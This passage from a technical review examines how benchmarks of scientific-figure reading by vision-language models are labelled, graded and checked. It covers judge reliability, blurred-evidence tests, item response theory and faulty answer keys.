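To check the labels, Wu and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini's with those of the papers' authors. They also had two co-authors of the same paper label 40 questions independently. They report both the percentage of matching labels and kappa, a measure that corrects agreement for chance:

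κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The version Wu and colleagues use assumes that graders who guess pick every label equally often, so chance agreement is 50% with two labels. For salience (relevance to the paper's main argument), GPT-5-mini and the authors agreed 63.8% of the time, so κ = (0.638 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.276.

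| Property | GPT-5-mini and authors | κ | Two co-authors | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question grammar | 93.1% | 0.86 | 100.0% | 1.00 |
| Figure useful | 91.4% | 0.83 | 87.5% | 0.75 |
| Answer correct | 81.9% | 0.64 | 97.4% | 0.95 |
| Answer quality | 73.1% | 0.46 | 86.8% | 0.74 |
| Figure and caption sufficient | 70.0% | 0.40 | 67.5% | 0.35 |
| Salience | 63.8% | 0.28 | 75.0% | 0.50 |
| Type of figure | 63.5% | 0.54 | not reported | not reported |

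GPT-5-mini's agreement with the authors on salience is worse than it looks. The authors called about 90% of the questions salient, so a judge that always answered "salient" would have agreed with them about 90% of the time. GPT-5-mini may have missed why some questions mattered, or the authors may have been generous towards questions about their own work. Either way, GPT-5-mini's labels are a poor substitute for the authors' judgement of importance.

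For almost a third of the questions, the co-authors also disagreed about whether the figure and caption were sufficient. This estimate is rough because it comes from only two annotators and 40 questions, but it concerns the boundary between inference questions and those that need outside knowledge. After the annotators discussed the guidelines and aligned their standards, agreement rose to about 95% or more on every property. People can therefore learn to apply a common rule, but different teams may settle on different rules. If a test's labels are unreliable, some lookup and inference questions will be labeled as insight questions and vice versa, which tends to make the categories' spreads of scores look more alike.

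Wu and colleagues also tested whether models can write questions that go beyond a figure. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, only the title, abstract, figure and caption. On nine papers set aside for testing, GPT-5-mini rated 45.6% of its questions as going beyond the figure and caption. After they trained the model on the dataset, that share rose to 53.3%, and the share of salient questions rose from 56.7% to 62.2%. These gains are small, and GPT-5-mini's ratings often differed from those of human experts on both properties.

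### Four properties of insight questions

The label "insight" can refer to at least four properties of a question. The first is the number of steps (readings, comparisons and calculations) needed to reach the answer. The second is whether the answer depends on knowledge from outside the figure, such as the purpose of the experiment. The third is how many answers a fair grader would accept. The fourth is whether answering requires deciding which finding matters.

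These properties do not always occur together. Six example questions illustrate this:

1. What is the label of the y-axis? This is one of CharXiv's descriptive questions.
2. Which method's accuracy fell more between Sessions 1 and 9? This is one of CharXiv's reasoning questions.
3. What suggests disorder in the lead iodide films? This is D'Souza and colleagues' question about broad X-ray peaks.
4. Why does a model give so much weight to the word "suggest"? This cause question from Multimodal QUD is about a model that detects advice, and "suggest" is a typical sign of advice.
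5. What does the overlap between groups of tweets imply for modelling how people relate to each other? This is a consequence question from Multimodal QUD. According to the reference answer, tweets expressing different emotions do not form fully separate groups, and the emotions partly reflect the topics of the tweets.
6. What is the most interesting trend in this figure? This is adapted from a deliberately vague goal that Sahu and colleagues gave to agents.

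| Question | Steps | Outside knowledge | Acceptable answers | Judgement of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Axis label | 1 | No | One | No |
| 2. Larger fall in accuracy | At least 7 | No | One | No |
| 3. Disorder in films | A few | Yes | One | No |
| 4. Weight on "suggest" | 1 | Yes | A few | No |
| 5. Overlap between tweets | A few | Yes | Several | Yes |
| 6. Most interesting trend | Depends on the figure | Often | Many | Yes |

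The count of seven steps for the accuracy question covers four readings, two subtractions and one comparison. It assumes only two methods and leaves out finding the right lines. Despite these steps, the question has none of the other three properties. The question about the word "suggest" takes one reading of the figure, but answering it requires knowing what the model was trained to do.

Each property can also spread scores for a different reason. Models that often misread lines will do worse on the accuracy question, and models that know little about X-ray measurements will do worse on the question about films. On the question about the most interesting trend, two equally good answers may get different marks because the grader prefers one. If a category mixes all these questions, we can't tell from its spread which ability separates the models.

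Test builders could investigate this by changing one property of a question at a time. For example, they could repeat the question about lead iodide films with an added sentence explaining that broad peaks can mean poorly aligned crystals. If the models' scores moved closer together and stayed well below the maximum, differences in knowledge would probably explain part of the original spread.

### One question with different labels

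The accuracy question is a reasoning question in CharXiv, the harder of its two categories. By Sahu and colleagues' definitions it would be descriptive, because it is about what happened, not why. In Multimodal QUD it would be a comparison question, one of the two types that can most often be answered from the figure alone. Curcio would call answering it "reading between the data." A model's improvement on this question would therefore count as better reasoning under CharXiv's categories but better description under Sahu and colleagues'.

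The reverse can happen too. Sahu and colleagues' example of a diagnostic insight is a word cloud, which shows the most common words in incident reports in larger type. In a figure-reading test, asking for the largest word would be a lookup question.

Which benchmark has the largest share of high-level questions can also depend on how the questions are sorted. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort 100 questions each from Multimodal QUD, SPIQA (a test on figures from scientific papers) and the older chart test ChartQA into three levels. It labelled 21% of SPIQA's questions as evaluative, the highest level, compared with 7% for Multimodal QUD and none for ChartQA. But when they sorted the questions by their opening words, 76% of those in Multimodal QUD asked for explanations or relationships, compared with 29% in SPIQA and 4% in ChartQA.

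## Grading answers and checking that the figure was used

A grader marks each reply by comparing it with the reference answer. This is easy when the answer is a single letter but hard when it is a paragraph about what an experiment means, so the grading method limits which questions a test can include. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the model read the figure, so test builders must check that separately.

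### Rules for short answers

An exact-match grader gives a point only if the reply and the reference contain the same characters, usually ignoring capitalization and extra spaces. Its typical error is to reject a correct answer written in a different form, such as "0.50" or "about 0.5" when the reference is "0.5".

*SciVQA 2025* (Borisova, Rauscher and Rehm, 2025) describes a competition to answer questions about 3,000 figures from computational linguistics papers. Of the 4,200 answers given by the baseline model, GPT-4.1-mini, 1,564 did not exactly match the reference answer. In 202 of these, the model had answered a question that could not be answered from the figure. Students sorted the rest by type of error. The largest group (37.1%) involved colours, shapes or positions, but 20.9% involved the format of a number, such as a missing unit or a single value where the reference gave a range.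 The model may have read the figure correctly in some of the cases with format errors.

Reference answers can also be wrong. The students flagged 111 of the 4,200 reference answers (2.6%) as incorrect. They found these while reviewing answers that had failed, so there may be more. Very hard items are especially suspect. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) audited 23,250 items from 18 vision-language benchmarks and found 695 that none of 12 models ever got right. Human reviewers confirmed that 27.8% of these were faulty.

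Numerical tolerance means accepting any number close enough to the reference. Under the grading instructions for SciFigBench, the benchmark from *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, a percentage is correct if it is within 3 percentage points of the reference. PlotGround requires an answer to be within 5% of the reference value. For a reference of 50%, the two rules are similar, accepting 47–53% and 47.5–52.5%. For a reference of 4%, the first accepts 1–7% and the second only 3.8–4.2%.

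A wide tolerance can hide a serious misreading. Suppose two lines end at 42% and 40%, and a model mixes them up in the legend. Both of its readings count as correct under the 3-point rule. But a narrow tolerance can require more precision than the plot allows.

With multiple choice, the grader only has to find the chosen letter, so it makes few mistakes. But a lucky guess earns the same point as a careful reading of the figure. A model can also pick an answer by ruling out implausible options, without using the figure.

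### Word-overlap scores

Longer answers rarely match a reference exactly, so some tests count shared words. In ROUGE-1, precision is the share of the reply's words that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply. The score combines the two as F1, with the same formula that Zhu and colleagues used for insights in tables of data. ROUGE-L is similar but counts only words that appear in the same order in both.

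The question about the invented plot of two image classifiers is whether it shows that the new method reduces forgetting. The reference answer might be "Both methods lose 30 points, so forgetting is the same."

| Reply | Correct? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, the decline is identical." | Yes | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| "Both methods lose points, so forgetting is not the same." | No | 0.90 | 0.90 |

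The correct reply shares only "the" and "is" with the reference, so P = 2/5 and R = 2/10. The wrong reply shares nine words out of ten, and the "not" that makes it wrong lowers its score only slightly.

Borisova and colleagues ranked the competition's seven teams by the average of their F1 scores on ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and BERTScore. BERTScore compares word embeddings, so synonyms count as similar.

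| | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.983 | 0.880 |
| Best team | 0.805 | 0.804 | 0.985 | 0.865 |
| GPT-4.1-mini baseline | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.976 | 0.796 |
| Last team | 0.607 | 0.606 | 0.959 | 0.724 |

The first and last teams are 0.20 apart on ROUGE-1 but only 0.03 apart on BERTScore. Borisova and colleagues note that BERTScore gives high similarity scores to short answers with different meanings, such as options "A" and "B". Including BERTScore in the average raises every system's score and narrows the gaps between teams.

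The best team's average is only 0.015 below that of the human annotators. This is weak evidence that its system reads figures almost as well as people do. The team trained its model on the competition's questions and answers, so the model may have learned the wording of the reference answers, which would raise its word-overlap scores.

### L3Score

A language model can compare meanings instead of words. Pramanick, Chellappa and Venugopalan (2024), in *SPIQA*, proposed a score of this kind, called L3Score, for questions about figures and tables in computer science papers. GPT-4o receives the question, the reference and the reply, and has to say "yes" or "no" to whether the two answers mean the same thing. The score comes from the probabilities that GPT-4o assigns to those two words:

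L3Score = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)).

If p(yes) is 0.60 and p(no) is 0.20, the score is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. A reply therefore gets partial credit when the judge is unsure.

OpenAI's service returns probabilities for only the five most likely words. If neither "yes" nor "no" is among them, the score is 0. If only one is missing, Pramanick and colleagues estimate its probability as the fifth word's probability or the total left over after the top five, whichever is smaller. For example, if p(yes) is 0.90, the fifth word has 0.01 and 0.02 is left over, the estimate for "no" is 0.01 and the score is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.01) = 0.99.

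The choice between word overlap and L3Score makes a large difference to how far apart models appear. These results are percentages for 666 questions.

| | ROUGE-L | L3Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.2 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35.5 | 53.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B after training on SPIQA | 36.0 | 45.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.7 | 13.9 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro and the original LLaVA, a small open model, are less than one point apart on ROUGE-L but about 40 points apart on L3Score. Training LLaVA on SPIQA's questions added 1.3 points to its ROUGE-L score and 31.6 to its L3Score. GPT-4o's first place is less convincing because it also judged the answers.

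L3Score typically errs by rejecting a good answer that differs from the reference. The judge isn't given the figure, so it can't check whether a different answer is also true. An experienced AI researcher answered a fifth of the questions and scored 68.1, while GPT-4o scored 66.4 on the same questions. The gap was wider in choosing the right figure or table, which the researcher did 94.9% of the time and GPT-4o 86.6%. Pramanick and colleagues attribute the similar scores to each question having a single reference answer.

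### How reliable model judges are

Most tests that use a model as judge rely on its verdict alone, including CharXiv, which scores each reply 1 or 0. One way to check such a judge is to repeat the grading with another. For SciFigBench's reasoning questions, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 3 gave the same mark 87.2% of the time. Mistral's marks were 3.2 points higher on average, but the eight models ranked in the same order under both judges, so disagreement over individual marks need not change a ranking.

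Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 13 small open models as graders of chart answers and captions written by Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. The graders chose the better of two answers in some trials and rated a single answer from 1 to 5 in others. The researchers compared these judgments with those of GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B, a larger model trained to grade.

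The best small judge, LLaVA-Critic-7B, chose the same answer as the two larger models in 77–80% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. ChartGemma, though trained specifically on charts, scored 0% because it didn't follow the instructions or reply in the required format. Adding a reference answer didn't significantly change how often the judges agreed with GPT-4o.

The judges also had biases unrelated to correctness. Laskar and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers to see whether the decision changed, and all ten judges they measured showed some position bias. They also checked whether wrong choices were related to answer length, and found that LLaVA-Critic-7B, the most accurate judge, had the strongest bias toward longer answers. This would affect insight questions more than lookup questions, because padding can make an explanation look thorough but doesn't improve an axis label.

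Agreement with GPT-4o is also an imperfect measure of quality. When two of the researchers rated 100 responses, their ratings differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 0.93 points on the five-point scale.

Asking a judge for several ratings at once can make them less reliable. In *Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges for Real-World Evaluation of Chart Models* (2025), Laskar, Islam and colleagues asked for factual correctness and informativeness in one prompt instead of two. Qwen2-VL-7B's agreement with the reference judgments fell from 66.7% to 40.6%. LLaVA-Critic-7B's fell from 76.8% to zero because that model stopped following the instructions. These are small models, but anyone using a judge with a long list of criteria should check that it can handle them together.

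### Rubrics for free text

A rubric breaks the grading of a long answer into smaller decisions. SciFigBench includes a task in which models describe a whole figure, and GPT-4o grades each description against a checklist, with 14 items for a bar chart, 15 for a line plot and 11 for a pie chart. For each item, such as the axis labels or the legend, it decides whether the description covers it and gets it right. A major error of fact or omission costs 5 points and a minor one 2, while problems of clarity cost half as much. With total penalty P and N checklist items, the score is

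max(0, 100 − 100P / 5N).

A bar-chart description with one major and one minor error of fact has P = 7, so it scores 100 − 700/70 = 90.

Three human annotators scored 120 descriptions by four models, using the same rubric as the judge, GPT-4o. They agreed closely on the 39 descriptions that two of them scored. GPT-4o's scores were 15 points lower than theirs on average, but the difference ranged from 9.4 points for Gemma 3 27B to 25.6 for GPT-5.2. The gap between these two models was therefore about 16 points smaller in GPT-4o's scores than in the annotators' scores.

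The judge, GPT-4o, also marked 79 descriptions as failing to state the chart's purpose, a fault that people found in only one. People found invented content in 30 descriptions, but GPT-4o caught it in two of them. A judge that misses invented content would be a poor choice for insight questions, where a wrong answer may be plausible but made up.

Breaking up an answer before checking it can cause errors. *ChartFI*, a test of chart descriptions, compared several ways of finding false statements. A judge that read the whole description beside the chart found 88% of them, while a method that split the text into separate facts and checked each with code found 73%. One reason was that splitting lost details. For example, "significantly increase" could become "increases", which removed the exaggeration before it could be checked.

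### Why insight answers are harder to grade

An insight question, unlike an axis label with its one correct wording, can have several defensible answers, including some that contradict the reference. In the invented plot, both methods lose 30 points, so the reference answer is that the new method does not reduce forgetting. But a careful reader might point out that the new method lost 37.5% of its original accuracy (30 points out of 80) and the old one 42.9% (30 out of 70), so the new method forgot less in relative terms. A judge that only compares this answer with the reference will mark it wrong.

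Grading is also less certain when the question is which finding matters most, because graders can check a value against the figure but can't use the figure to resolve a disagreement about importance. Even co-authors of the same paper, when labelling questions for Multimodal QUD, agreed on which ones were salient only 75% of the time.

ChartFI is the most direct attempt to grade this. Seven models each wrote a description of at least 150 words for 896 charts, most of them from computer science papers. The benchmark has four main scores:

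- Faithfulness is the share of statements in the description that are correct.
- Coverage is an F1 score for how well its points match those in a reference description.
- Informativeness gives more weight to trends and interpretation than to details such as axis labels.
- Acuity is the average of up to five ratings of how well the description uses knowledge of the field.

Gemini 3.1 Pro gives each acuity rating on a scale from 1 to 5. One of these ratings, insight prioritization, measures how well an answer emphasizes the most important findings and explains why they matter.

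| | ROUGE | Faithfulness | Insight prioritization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.221 | 95.0% | 3.32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.216 | 94.7% | 3.20 |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 0.194 | 86.4% | 3.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.214 | 87.1% | 2.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.194 | 85.9% | 2.76 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.192 | 73.5% | 2.16 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.200 | 81.3% | 1.73 |

Word overlap is almost useless here. InternVL3.5-14B has a higher ROUGE score than Qwen3.5-plus but is 1.3 points lower on insight prioritization.

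The insight ratings span 1.59 points, or 40% of the distance from 1 to 5, while the faithfulness scores span 21.5% of their scale. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because insight is a judge's rating and faithfulness is a proportion of statements, so a point on one scale has no fixed equivalent on the other. The wider spread in insight therefore doesn't show that insight separates these models more than accuracy does.

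To check the ratings, six experts scored 80 of the descriptions. The researchers measured agreement by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two graders put the descriptions in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. If no scores are tied, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of descriptions and d is the difference between the two ranks of each one. For insight prioritization, Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation with the experts was 0.83. GPT-5.4, tried as an alternative judge, reached 0.76. The two models agreed with each other slightly more (0.86) than either did with the experts, so they may share some preferences that people don't.

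It's hard to know how much better a judge could do. The experts' correlation with one another was also 0.83 for acuity as a whole, but this comes from two pairs of experts who each rated only six descriptions. Rank correlation also doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low overall, so a judge who gave every description one point too few would still have a perfect correlation.

The reference descriptions are another source of doubt, because a score based on matching a list of findings depends partly on who wrote the list. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro drafted the descriptions, using passages from the papers, and the researchers corrected them. For 43 charts, the researchers also obtained descriptions from the people who had published the charts. These authors wrote more about how the charts were constructed and stressed the advantages of their own methods. When their descriptions became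 the references, coverage scores fell and the two Qwen models did relatively well, but the models' order on acuity stayed the same.

### Asking the question without the image

The most common way to check that a test measures figure reading is to remove the figure. Yuan and colleagues had five models answer all 23,250 items from the text alone, eight times each, which gave 40 answers per item. They discarded an item if more than half of these answers were correct, or more than 80% for yes/no questions. This removed 9,465 items, or 40.7%.

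Without the images, the models answered 51.2% of questions correctly on MMMU, a benchmark of expert knowledge, and 66.7% on AI2D, which has questions about diagrams. None of the 18 benchmarks is devoted to figures from research papers, so the share of questions that models can answer correctly without the image could be quite different in a figure-reading test.

Yuan and colleagues give two reasons why a model can answer a question without the image. Sometimes the wording of the question or the options leaves only one plausible answer, and sometimes the model has already learned the fact. Prior knowledge is a particular risk for insight questions about well-known results. For example, a model that has learned that larger language models usually have lower perplexity can describe the trend in a plot of perplexity against model size without seeing it.

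Yuan and colleagues then removed items that nearly every model got right and items that reviewers found faulty, leaving 7,262. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but their ranking hardly changed (ρ = 0.98). The paper reports that the test became 78% better at separating models, as measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average). This measure rises when the average falls, even if the standard deviation stays the same. The standard deviation itself, calculated from the published scores, rose by about 20%, from 9.8 to 11.7 points.

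The filters affected some categories much more than others. The average score fell from 72.9% to 40.3% on expert-knowledge questions and from 31.1% to 22.5% on visual logic. Comparing categories before filtering could therefore make knowledge questions look much easier than they are when answering requires the image.

Not every test has this problem. In *MM-CoT* (2025), a test of visual reasoning with carefully designed wrong options, accuracy dropped steeply when the images and videos were removed. However, a steep drop shows only that the image helps, and a general impression of it may be enough. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that heavily degrading the images in general vision-language benchmarks caused only small losses. When the researchers erased the object a question was about, models often still confidently said it was there, apparently because the rest of the scene made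 it likely.

### Shuffling the options

A model may favour one answer position, such as option A. To detect this, testers can repeat each multiple-choice question with the options in a different order. With five options, rotating the list puts the correct answer in each position once, so a model that always picks A will be right exactly one time in five. If a question counts as correct only when the model gets all five versions right, a model that guesses independently each time has a (1/5)⁵ chance of success, or about 0.03%.

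Shuffling the answer options does not show that the model used the figure. If only one option is plausible, a model can pick it in every order without looking at the figure. Shuffling therefore works best combined with removing the image.

### Blurring the evidence

Hiding only the evidence that an answer depends on is a more precise test than removing the whole image. SciFigBench, from a team led by researchers at the University of Aberdeen, did this with 250 bar charts, line plots and pie charts from 187 preprints about language processing and machine learning.

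Software first located all the text in each figure. GPT-4o then proposed a label or number to hide, and human annotators confirmed the choice or replaced it. In 228 cases, nothing else in the figure revealed the hidden text, so the correct answer was that it was unreadable. In another 215, a reader could work it out, for example from the regular spacing of the numbers on an axis. The models then answered a question about the hidden text without any hint that the image had been altered.

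In one chart, the researchers blurred the label "Academic Funding". GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", a category that appeared nowhere in the chart. Across the 228 unrecoverable cases, GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer 96% of the time and expressed uncertainty 8% of the time. The percentages add up to more than 100% because an answer can include both a guess and a statement that the label is unclear. Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71% of cases.

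The table shows the main results for all eight models. "Inferred text" is the share of specific answers that were correct when the hidden text could be worked out. The last two columns, explained below, range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| | Reasoning questions | Admitted text was unreadable | Inferred text | False premises | False captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.0% | 71% | 66% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
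| GPT-5.2 | 78.4% | 8% | 59% | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.4% | 15% | 29% | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.0% | 7% | 22% | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.5% | 19% | 34% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 40.6% | 7% | 24% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 8% | 14% | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 8.6% | 5% | 15% | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 differ by less than 3 points on the reasoning questions but by 63 points on reporting that text is unreadable. A test with only clear figures would not reveal this difference, which matters in practice because scanned or shrunken figures often contain unreadable text.

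The type of prompt also affected how often the models mentioned the unreadable text. When asked to describe the blurred figure, GPT-5.2 mentioned it in 23% of cases, almost three times as often as when asked a direct question. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned it less often when describing the figure (59%) than when answering a direct question (71%).

Of the four categories of reasoning question, pattern analysis, which involves finding trends and anomalies, is the closest to insight.

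| | Lowest score | Highest score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 13.0% | 89.2% | 76.2 points |
| Computation | 6.2% | 82.8% | 76.6 points |
| Comparison | 3.5% | 89.6% | 86.1 points |
| Pattern analysis | 16.0% | 72.0% | 56.0 points |

The models' scores were closest together on pattern analysis. This is weak evidence against the idea that higher-level questions always spread scores more. All eight pattern-analysis scores are even whole numbers, which would be very unlikely with 250 questions, so they probably rest on a much smaller sample. Also, even the pattern questions are closer to inference than to insight. One is whether models with similar scores in one panel also have similar scores in another.

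### False premises and false captions

A model that relies on the figure should detect when a question or caption contradicts it. For each SciFigBench figure, GPT-4o wrote three misleading questions, which human annotators reviewed. One was about something that wasn't in the figure, such as a nonexistent benchmark line at 20. Another included a wrong value, such as about 20 errors for a method when the chart showed 14. The third was one of SciFigBench's unanswerable questions.

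A reply scored 1 for rejecting the premise, 0.5 for hedging and 0 for accepting it. The unanswerable questions were the easiest. GPT-5.2 scored 0.92 on them, compared with 0.77 on questions about things that didn't exist and 0.75 on those with wrong values. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.94, 0.63 and 0.76, respectively.

GPT-5.2's high scores here seem to conflict with how readily it invented text for blurred labels. The prompts may partly explain the difference. For the misleading questions, the researchers told the models to say clearly if something was not present in the figure, but they gave no hint of a problem when asking about blurred text. A model may therefore be more likely to report missing information when the prompt asks it to.

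The researchers also altered the captions of 100 figures, keeping about 70% of each caption accurate and inserting two or three false claims, such as a wrong value or a reversed comparison. The models then described each figure with its altered caption beside it, and GPT-4o judged whether each description followed the image or the caption. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the image for 89% of the false claims that their descriptions addressed, while Phi-4 Multimodal did so for 5%.

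This score left out claims that a description didn't mention, so a model could avoid errors by writing less. A direct question would prevent this. For an insight question, testers could change the caption to state the opposite of what the plot shows, then ask for the main finding. A model that repeats the caption's claim has not checked it against the figure.

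## How difficulty, guessing and noise set the spread

On SciFigBench, the scores of eight models spanned 86 points on comparison questions but only 56 points on pattern analysis. Part of that difference may come from the test rather than the models. The spread of the same models' scores depends on how hard the items are, how easy they are to guess, how accurately the judge marks the answers and how many items there are. Simple formulas give the approximate size of each effect.

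### The item response curve

Item response theory, which researchers developed for testing people, estimates the chance that a particular test-taker gets a particular item right. A common version uses the curve

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

- p is the probability that the model answers the item correctly.
- θ (theta) is the model's ability.
- b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. A model whose ability equals b has a 50% chance.
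- a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the probability rises as ability passes b.

The scale has no natural zero, so only differences between θ and b matter. *SVLAT* (Do, Tang and colleagues, 2026) fitted this curve to the answers of 485 people on a test of reading scientific visualizations.

Suppose two models have abilities of 0 and 1, and a = 1 for every item. The last column of the table gives the gap between two later models with abilities of 4 and 5.

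| Items | b | Model with θ = 0 | Model with θ = 1 | Gap | Gap between later models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | −3 | 95.26% | 98.20% | 2.9 points | 0.1 points |
| Middling | 0.5 | 37.75% | 62.25% | 24.5 points | 1.8 points |
| Very hard | 4 | 1.80% | 4.74% | 2.9 points | 23.1 points |

The two models in each pair always differ by 1 in ability, but their scores differ clearly only on items of about their own level. The gap narrows on easy items because of a ceiling effect and on hard items because of a floor effect, as on GRAB's equation questions, which no model answered correctly. A category's spread therefore depends on which models researchers test and when. If the middling items were lookup questions and the very hard ones were insight questions, the earlier pair's scores would differ more on lookup questions, and the later pair's would differ more on insight questions.

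Scores on CharXiv have moved towards the ceiling. The four best of the 37 early models in the Stanford AIMS Lab's records scored between 69.5% and 79.6%, a range of about 10 points. The four recent models that Mercor lists are within 2.5 points of each other, although the two sets of scores may not use the same mix of questions.

Discrimination also affects the spread. Raising it to a = 2 widens the gap between the first two models on middling items from 24.5 to 46.2 points. On the very hard items, the gap shrinks to 0.2 points because a steeper curve is even flatter far from its midpoint. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) likewise reports that higher discrimination makes an item much more informative only when its difficulty is close to the model's ability.

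### The mix of difficulties in a category

The gap between two models on a category is the average of their gaps on its items, so it depends on the share of items at each level of difficulty. Suppose 80% of the lookup items are very easy and 20% are middling, while the insight items have the opposite mix. The first two models in the table would then be 7.3 points apart on lookup and 20.2 points apart on insight. This difference would come from the mix of difficulty, not from insight itself, and adding harder lookup items would remove it.

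Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, examined the mix of item difficulties in 25 benchmarks from fields such as mathematics, coding and medicine. In ten of them, the items would have to move by an average of at least 10% of the full difficulty range to be evenly spaced. Sun and colleagues also point out that a benchmark can miss real progress if it has no items at the difficulty level where a model improved. Small categories are more likely to have such gaps.

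The share of models that fail an item is an imperfect measure of its difficulty because it depends on which models took the test. Fitting the curve allows for this by estimating abilities and difficulties together, but researchers disagree about how well it works for AI models. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab says that such curves fit AI benchmark data well. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks usually have far more items and fewer test-takers than the exams the standard tools were designed for. *DatBench* (2026), a cleaned collection of vision-language tests from the company DatologyAI, says that hundreds of models are needed. Sun and colleagues used 12 models for most of their benchmarks and found that leaving one out changed little.

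A single ability score is also a simplification. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a term for how well each item suits each model. In figure reading, one model might read small labels well but do poorly on physics, while another does the reverse. The curve explains well why gaps shrink near the ends of the scale, but its estimates from a dozen models are rough.

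A simpler measure of discrimination is the correlation between success on one item and the score on all the others. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calculated this for 1,000 questions from a multiple-choice exam and found it fairly stable when the set of 122 models changed. DatBench uses a similar correlation to select items. For document-reading questions, the best 40% of the items provided about 90% of the total discrimination. Some items had negative correlations, meaning that weaker models did better on them than stronger ones.

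### Easy and hard items in the same category

CharXiv's item-level records are part of Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank*, a collection of 92.1 million graded responses from 270 benchmarks. The CharXiv page gives sample items across the range of difficulty, including these ten.

| Question | CharXiv category | Models correct |
|---|---|---|
| How many labels does the legend have? | Descriptive | 86% |
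| What is the step between ticks on the x-axis? | Descriptive | 78% |
| What is the rightmost labelled tick on the x-axis? | Descriptive | 70% |
| What is the step between ticks on the y-axis? | Descriptive | 51% |
| How many panels are there? | Descriptive | 43% |
| What is the lowest labelled tick on the y-axis? | Descriptive | 35% |
| Which method's accuracy falls more? | Reasoning | 27% |
| How much do two key rates differ? | Reasoning | 16% |
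| Which panel has the highest bar? | Reasoning | 8% |
| What are the names in the legend? | Descriptive | 0% |

Scores on the descriptive items range from 0% to 86%, and can differ greatly between two questions from nearly the same template. One such question asked for the step on a chart's x-axis, and most models correctly answered 0.2. The other asked for the y-axis step on a different chart, which had no constant numerical step, and only about half the models gave the correct answer, "Not Applicable". Because the lab chose the samples to cover the whole range, they don't show how common each level of difficulty is.

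An item that every model fails lowers all scores equally and adds nothing to the spread. The item about names in the legend appears to be one only because the judge marked at least one matching answer wrong. The answer key reads "simulated microlensing, 'random source, simulated CV", with a stray quotation mark before "random". Reka Flash, one of the 37 models tested, gave the same three names in the same order, without the stray mark.

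The order of the names may also be wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave all three names correctly but put "simulated CV" second, and two other models used the same order with a misspelling. CharXiv asks for the names from top to bottom, then left to right, and its judge requires that order. Confirming the right order requires checking the chart, but the 0% is not good evidence that this legend is hard to read.

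Marks can also be too generous. On the question about the highest bar, GPT-4o left out the "t" in the panel's title and still got the point. Only three models were marked correct on this question, so GPT-4o's point is a third of the total awarded for it.

If a share w of a category's items have unusable answer keys and every model fails them, the score gaps between models shrink to 1 − w of their true size. If 5% of items are faulty in this way, a 20-point gap becomes 19. The effect on rankings can be much larger when the best models score close to 100%, because faulty items then make up most of their apparent errors. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs*, up to 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, were faulty. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the lab revised the test and second from the top afterwards.

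Item-level records make faulty items easier to find. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) used unusual patterns of right and wrong answers to flag suspicious questions in nine benchmarks, and up to 84% of the flagged questions were flawed. DatBench gave GPT-5.2 the items that all its models had failed, along with the reference answers, and asked it to look for wrong keys, ambiguous wording and illegible images. This removed 17.2% of the questions in ChartQA Pro, a hard chart test written by experts. The DatBench team acknowledges that such a judge may mistake valid specialist reasoning for an error, which is a particular risk for insight questions.

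### Sampling error

A test contains only some of the questions that its builders could have asked. With a different selection, each model's score would be slightly different. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical size of this variation, for answers marked right or wrong:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ),

where p is the model's accuracy and n is the number of items. With 50 items and p = 0.5, it is √(0.25 / 50) = 0.071, or 7.1 points.

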